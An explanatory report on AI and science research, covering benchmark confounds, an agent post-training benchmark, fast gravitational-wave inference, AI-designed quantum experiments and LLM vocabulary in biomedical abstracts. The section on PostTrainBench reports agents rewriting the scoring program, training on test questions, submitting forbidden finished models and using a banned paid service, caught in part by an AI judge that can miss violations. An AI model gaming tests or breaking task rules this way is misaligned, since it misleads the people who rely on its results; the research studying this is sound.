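New language models usually beat older ones on *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare them. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, whose paper lists both MPI-IS and the Center as affiliations, asked how much of that lead comes from preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* distinguishes training on the test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which is like practising with old exam papers. Such practice is legitimate, but it makes a student hard to compare with one who has never seen the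 format.

They divided more than 50 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, into those released before and after November 2023. They compared the two groups on benchmarks including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by about 7 points on MMLU and by more than twice that on GSM8K.

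The researchers then trained every model, old and new, on the same practice material for each benchmark. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Before the extra training, the Chinese Qwen 1.5 models appeared to make better use of computation than Meta's Llama 2 or the older Pythia family, but afterwards the three were roughly level.

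Changing the question format produced the same pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers normally check which answer a model rates as the most probable continuation of the text. In this format, the newer models had no advantage at equal computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues turned the same questions into multiple choice with lettered answers, the newer models pulled ahead, but practice with lettered questions removed the lead. The lead evidently came from greater familiarity with the lettered format rather than greater knowledge of the answers.

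On some benchmarks, small models do no better than chance, and scores rise only above a certain model size, a pattern researchers call *emergence*. With the practice material, smaller models scored above chance too.

Models that used more computation still did better after the adjustment, so the results don't show that language models had stopped improving. A model that handles a task well without further training is also more useful. The experiment covers base models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much preparation contributes to the scores of today's much stronger models. Most developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers had to infer what it contained from how little the newer models gained. A buyer or regulator who compares two models on a benchmark would do well to ask how each one was prepared for it.

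### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do *post-training* on their own. Post-training is the stage in which engineers train a base model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of problem. Without it, the model is of little use as an assistant. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run programs and search the web. Five of the seven authors, including Bethge and Andriushchenko, belonged to the Center, and the other two belonged to Thoughtful Lab, a company that helped fund the work. Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping and Sahar Abdelnabi lead the Center's newer groups on AI safety.

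Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks, a single H100 processor and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The agent collected about 203,000 examples, but training on them took too long and stopped before it finished. It then cut the number to 20,000 and fixed a problem with a missing file, after which the model solved 29 per cent of the problems. After a last round with 30,000 examples, the model solved 37 per cent, up from zero at the start.

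The best agent in the first published results, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the base models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' own tuned versions. Much of the agent's gain was probably not new ability. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong form, so they scored well below chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in front of the questions, the base models reached 18.1 per cent without any training, about two thirds of the agent's gain.

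The average also combines very different results across tasks. More than a third of Opus 4.6's gain came from BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software tool in exactly the right form. Agents sometimes outperformed the models' developers on this test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. However, the agent was tuning the model for a single purpose, while Google had tuned its version for many.

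### How agents cheated and who noticed

The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a model that someone else had tuned. In early trials, one agent rewrote the scoring program to raise its result, and another downloaded a finished model. Rank and colleagues clarified the instructions and added a judge, a separate AI agent that used GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge read each run's code and decided whether the run had used test questions or a forbidden model. Flagged runs got only the base model's score.

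Agents continued to cheat under clearer rules. In a later group, the judge found 23 cases of training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a code comment stating that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted the developer's finished model and explained this in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later. The researchers suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could take into account.

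Some cases may have been mistakes, because the public BFCL files label the test questions as "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used these questions, and its record score of 89 per cent comes from BFCL, the test on which it most often broke the rules. The score stands because the judge did not flag that run, but the authors acknowledge that the judge can miss violations or report ones that did not occur. They do not give its error rate.

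Opus 4.6 had the highest average and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, but their data support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags.

### Newer scores

Agents have improved quickly since the first results. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent. The paper also won an award at a workshop on self-improving AI, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* (2026). In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 per cent for a specialised system running on GLM-5.2, a model that reached 31.7 per cent in ordinary agent software. The specialised system chooses its methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time to isolate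 the effect of each change.

| Test (per cent) | Base models | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
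| Tool use (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Rank and colleagues had expected that agents could reach about 30 per cent by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and that going higher would be harder. The newest scores are above that level. The largest remaining gaps are in writing and competition mathematics. Stronger models than those in the table are already available, so agents can probably do better now than the table shows.

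### Causes in the laboratory and systems in use

PostTrainBench also shows how much a comparison depends on what the experimenter holds constant. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7 per cent with an open-source alternative. The model was the same, so the software must account for most of the difference, and a score attributed only to the model would be misleading. The researchers also made the changes themselves in the experiments with restyled photographs and shared practice material, so those results support the same kind of inference.

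They could do so only by fixing conditions that vary in practice. The 12 flags in 84 runs, for instance, are not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would break rules at a company. An explicit ban on generating data with the paid service made that violation much rarer, so the rate depends on the wording of the instructions as well as the model. A company's staff might also check the work halfway through, or give the agent a goal that it can't reach by copying answers. Finding out how often agents cheat under those conditions would require recording what they do at work and checking it without relying on another model's judgement alone.

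## Results in physics and a study of AI-written abstracts

The Cluster wants machine learning to take a central role in scientific discovery. Benchmark scores for AI agents can't show whether it has, so the work scientists have done with it is a better test. Physicists in Tübingen and elsewhere use a neural network to interpret signals from colliding stars, and a language model to write programs that design quantum experiments. A group working on biomedical papers has measured how widely language models are used in scientific writing, rather than in discovery.

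### Locating colliding stars in a second

A neutron star is the collapsed core of a dead star, heavier than the Sun but only about 20 kilometres across. Two neutron stars orbiting each other lose energy as gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, and spiral inwards until they merge. The waves reach detectors on Earth minutes before any light from the collision, and the light soon fades, so astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes. When detectors first recorded such a merger, in August 2017, astronomers took 11 hours to find the light.

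The signal from a neutron star merger depends on 17 unknown quantities, including the two masses, the distance and the position in the sky. Conventional software finds their posterior distribution by comparing the data with predicted signals for a vast number of combinations of values. One of the best methods needs six minutes to locate the source and two hours to estimate all 17 quantities. Dax, Green and colleagues (2025) reduced the full analysis to one second in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*. Their team included Jakob Macke and Bernhard Schölkopf, and the 2024 preprint acknowledges funding from the Cluster.

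They used *simulation-based inference*, which exploits the fact that calculating the signal from a given pair of stars is much easier than working back from a signal to the stars:

1. Draw values for the 17 quantities at random from a plausible range, the prior.
2. Calculate the wave that such a pair would send out, and add artificial detector noise.
3. Give the noisy signal to a neural network, which returns a probability distribution over the 17 quantities. Adjust the network so that it assigns more probability to the values from step 1. After enough examples, its output comes close to the posterior.
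4. Give the trained network a real signal and draw samples from the distribution it returns.
5. Check each sample against the physics and reweight it.

The training used 30 million simulated signals and took five to seven days on one H100 processor, but it does not have to be repeated for each new detection.

In the last step, each sample θ receives a weight:

w = p(d|θ) · p(θ) / q(θ|d)

Here p(d|θ) is the probability of the data d if θ is true, p(θ) is the prior, and q(θ|d) is the probability that the network gave to θ. Suppose the network draws 50 samples that place the source nearby and 50 that place it far away, but the physics makes "nearby" four times as probable. Each nearby sample then gets a weight of 1.6 and each distant one 0.4, which restores the correct ratio of 80 to 20. However, 100 unequally weighted samples carry less information than 100 equally weighted ones. The *effective*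 number of samples is (Σw)² / Σw², here about 74, so the efficiency is 74 per cent. A low efficiency indicates that the network's answer was poor. The efficiency for the 2017 merger was 10.8 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the conventional analysis.

Dax and his co-authors had already done this for black holes, but their older software became unreliable on signals longer than about 16 seconds. Neutron stars produce signals that last for hundreds of seconds. The speed at which the pitch rises depends mainly on one combination of the masses, the *chirp mass*:

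M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

For two stars of 1.4 solar masses each, M is about 1.22 solar masses. With a rough estimate of M, researchers can cancel most of the oscillations in the signal and store the rest at a lower resolution, which shrinks the data about a hundredfold. The estimate must be within 0.005 solar masses, so the researchers trained one network to handle many narrow mass ranges. For a new signal, the software tries 241 overlapping ranges in less than a second and picks the best fit.

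On simulated signals, the area of sky with a 90 per cent chance of containing the source was typically 30 per cent smaller than with BAYESTAR, a program that gives quick approximate locations. The network also reproduced the published results for the two neutron-star mergers that detectors had recorded, in 2017 and 2019. It can start analysing the incomplete signal minutes before the stars merge. The comparison with two hours slightly overstates the gain in speed, because Dax and colleagues also list two programs that complete the full analysis in 21 to 33 minutes. The network is still more than a thousand times faster than those programs.

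Real noise is a harder problem than speed. The simulations assume that the noise is Gaussian and that its statistical properties stay the same throughout the signal. The researchers can give the network a measurement of the current noise level so that it can account for a noisier detector, but a sudden disturbance, or *glitch*, may still distort its results. One overlapped with the 2017 signal, which could explain why the source's true position lay near the edge of the area that the network gave before the merger. Reweighting doesn't solve this, since p(d|θ) rests on the same assumptions about noise as the simulations. The efficiency will probably drop if a signal looks very unlike the training data, but the network and the check can also produce the same wrong answer. Dax and colleagues suggest training on recorded detector noise, which would let the network learn such disturbances along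 with the signal.

### Programs that design quantum experiments

Designing an experiment is more open-ended than analysing a merger, where the aim is to recover quantities that have true values, using a theory that physicists already trust. Mario Krenn works on experiments with photons, the particles of light. A photon can be in mode 0 (horizontally polarised, for example), in mode 1 (vertically polarised) or in a superposition of both. Photons are *entangled* if their joint state can't be described by describing each photon separately. The four-photon GHZ state, |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, is a superposition of all four photons in mode 0 and all four in mode 1.

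Physicists create such states by combining sources that emit photons in pairs. The number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the number of photons, so physicists began using computers to search for designs. By 2020 experimentalists had built some of these designs (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, 2020). But each search produced one arrangement for one state, and a person had to work out whether it contained a general idea.

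Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a language model to write a short Python program that generates the designs for a family of quantum states. The GHZ family has members with four, six, eight and more photons, and a ring design works for all of them. In the four-photon version, detectors A, B, C and D sit in a circle with a source between each pair of neighbours. Sources AB and CD emit photon pairs in mode 0, and BC and DA emit pairs in mode 1. The experiment counts only the cases in which every detector receives exactly one photon. In those cases, either AB and CD fired, which gives 0000, or BC and DA fired, which gives 1111, because any other two sources would leave a detector empty. The two cases cannot be distinguished, so the photons are in a superposition of both. With six detectors and six sources in alternating modes,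 the same argument gives |000000⟩ + |111111⟩. A program needs only a loop that places the sources around the ring, and a physicist who reads the loop can see why it works for every size.

The training resembles the gravitational-wave method in using a problem that is easy in only one direction. A computer can easily calculate the states a program produces, but finding a program that produces given states is hard. The researchers therefore generated 56 million examples from random programs and trained the model to predict the program from the first three states of a family.

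They then tried 20 families that physicists find interesting. For each family, the model wrote 800 to 2,500 programs in four hours, and the researchers calculated which states the programs would produce for its first five members.

| Best program for the family | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct for every size tested, design already known | 4 |
| Correct for every size tested, design new | 2 |
| Correct for the first three sizes only | 6 |
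| Wrong within the first three sizes | 8 |

The success rate was therefore 6 out of 20, or 2 of the 16 for which no general design was known. Some of those 16 may have no solution with the permitted equipment. In one of the two new families, no two neighbouring photons can both be in mode 1, a pattern that occurs in experiments with highly excited atoms. Its first three states have 5, 8 and 13 terms. The other new family comes from the Majumdar–Ghosh model, which describes a chain of interacting spins.

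The six partial successes show why somebody has to check each program beyond the examples the model was given. For a family called Dyck 1, the best program produced the right states for four, six and eight photons but left out terms for larger states. It also placed sources that contributed nothing. Three examples can fit more than one pattern, and the model had found one that wasn't intended. Even five correct sizes don't prove that the sixth will be correct, and Arlt and colleagues know of no straightforward way to prove that two programs agree for every size. If a program is readable, a physicist can at least look for an argument like the one about the ring. All these checks were calculations, and the 2024 paper reports no laboratory test of the new designs.

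Most of this work was done outside Tübingen. The preprint lists both Arlt and Krenn at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light. The journal version appeared in February 2026, after Krenn had moved to the Cluster, and the university's press release credits researchers at Tübingen with developing the system. Krenn's Urania algorithm, which designs gravitational-wave detectors, also dates from his earlier post, according to the institute's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Quanta Magazine reported that the first designs in that project seemed outlandish.

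The paper on a later system, AI-Mandel, does list Tübingen addresses. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) describe the system as a prototype of an AI physicist that comes up with ideas and implements them, including new variations of quantum teleportation. Unlike the earlier model, it works without being given a target state.

Across the field, AI methods have begun to propose entirely new layouts instead of adjusting a few settings, according to *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 *Nature* article. They still mostly rearrange parts that people supply. The 2024 model, for instance, could only place photon-pair sources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an open-ended AI scientist would have to invent new measurements when existing ones are inadequate, and eventually design and commission new instruments. By that standard, the two new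 families are real but modest discoveries.

### Counting words in 15 million abstracts

Language models have spread much faster as writing aids than as designers of experiments. Dmitry Kobak and three colleagues estimated how fast their use in writing spread by looking at words such as "delves", which suddenly became more common in biomedical papers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Kobak works at the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health, and the 2024 preprint also lists the Center as an affiliation.

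Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year and extended the trend from before ChatGPT to 2024:

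expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word's share of abstracts had fallen between 2021 and 2022, the researchers used the 2022 figure unchanged, which keeps the estimate cautious. For a word that rose from 10 per cent of abstracts in 2021 to 10.5 per cent in 2022, the expected share for 2024 is 11.5 per cent, so an actual share of 15 per cent leaves an excess of 3.5 percentage points.

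The excess for the word "potential" was 5.2 points. If language models caused it, at least 5.2 per cent of the abstracts must have been processed with one. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some edited abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Counting abstracts with at least one word from a longer list detects more of these abstracts. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The researchers took the average, 13.5 per cent, as their minimum for 2024, which is equivalent to at least 200,000 papers a year.

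Earlier new words in the literature were mostly nouns that named a subject, such as "coronavirus", but two thirds of the 379 excess style words in 2024 were verbs. Even the four most obvious Covid words had an excess of only 6.9 points in 2021.

The minimum was about 20 per cent in computational fields and in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, but about 5 per cent in papers from Britain and Australia. It was 25 per cent in the journal *Sensors* and 7 per cent in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. Differences in AI use may not be the only cause. Native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting the telltale words, and some journals publish faster, so new habits appear in them sooner.

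In August 2026, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak published a much higher estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, based on the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of the abstracts, against an expected 33 per cent. The old method takes the difference, 17 per cent, as the minimum share of abstracts edited by a model. But even if a model put "these" into every abstract it edited, the probability of the word would rise only from 33 to 100 per cent, a gain of 67 points. At least 17/67 of the abstracts, or 25 per cent, must therefore have been edited to produce the excess. With long word lists, the figure for that month rises to 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers. In passages of equal length, discussion sections showed about twice as much LLM use as methods sections.

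Holzwarth and colleagues treat these figures as estimates, no longer as minimums, so the figures depend more on the expected share. They estimate that 68 per cent of full papers in 2025 had some help. Words from one of their lists appeared in about 95 per cent of papers, and the calculation implies an expected share of about 84 per cent. If people's own vocabulary had drifted so that 90 per cent of papers would have contained the words anyway, the same calculation would give only 50 per cent. The researchers tested their method on artificial data and recovered the true share to within two points, but they supplied the human word frequencies, so the test could not reveal an error in the extrapolation. People may be picking up the words from chatbots, or deliberately avoiding them. Surveys offer some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of respondents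 used language models for writing. Others doubt the whole approach. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which looks for excess words in Korean, cites a paper titled *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*.

Word counts cannot show whether a particular author used a language model. Of every 100 abstracts in December 2025, 50 contained "these", and about 33 would have contained it without any language model, but the count does not identify which ones. It also does not measure quality, because a careful researcher who asks a chatbot to correct the English may end up with the same words as a *paper mill*, a business that sells fake studies.

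### Prediction without understanding

The word study used little more than word counts and a straight-line extrapolation. It contributes to the Cluster's other aim, understanding how machine learning affects science. Philosophical work is also part of that aim, including the question of whether scientists learn anything from a method that gives correct answers without reasons. Krenn describes this difficulty in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), where he recalls that his group often needed days or weeks to understand an AI's solution, "if we understood them at all".

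*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* describes a gap between model and phenomenon that is a more general reason for concern. A possible reply, based on the physics projects, is that the understanding need not come from the network. In the gravitational-wave work, it comes from the theory of gravity that people built into the simulations, and the network only speeds up the search for matching stars. In the quantum work, it comes from the program, which shows how the experiment works but not how the network arrived at it. The university's press release therefore goes too far when it suggests that the code reveals the idea behind the AI's solution process, though a physicist who wants to build the experiment hardly needs to know how the network found it. The reply is weaker for a network that predicts disease from brain scans, because nobody has a reliable simulator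 of the disease or a short program to read.

Holzwarth and colleagues argue that people think as they write, so scientists who merely proofread a model's text may overlook sloppy arguments. They also present the counterargument that language models help non-native English speakers and can give scientists more time for research. They estimate that use in 2025 was 72 per cent in countries without a native English-speaking majority and 37 per cent in the others, so much of it may well be translation and polishing. A scientist who has worked out an argument in Korean and asks a model to translate it has already done the thinking. The worry applies more when a model drafts a discussion section from a table of results, but the two uses can't be told apart from word counts.
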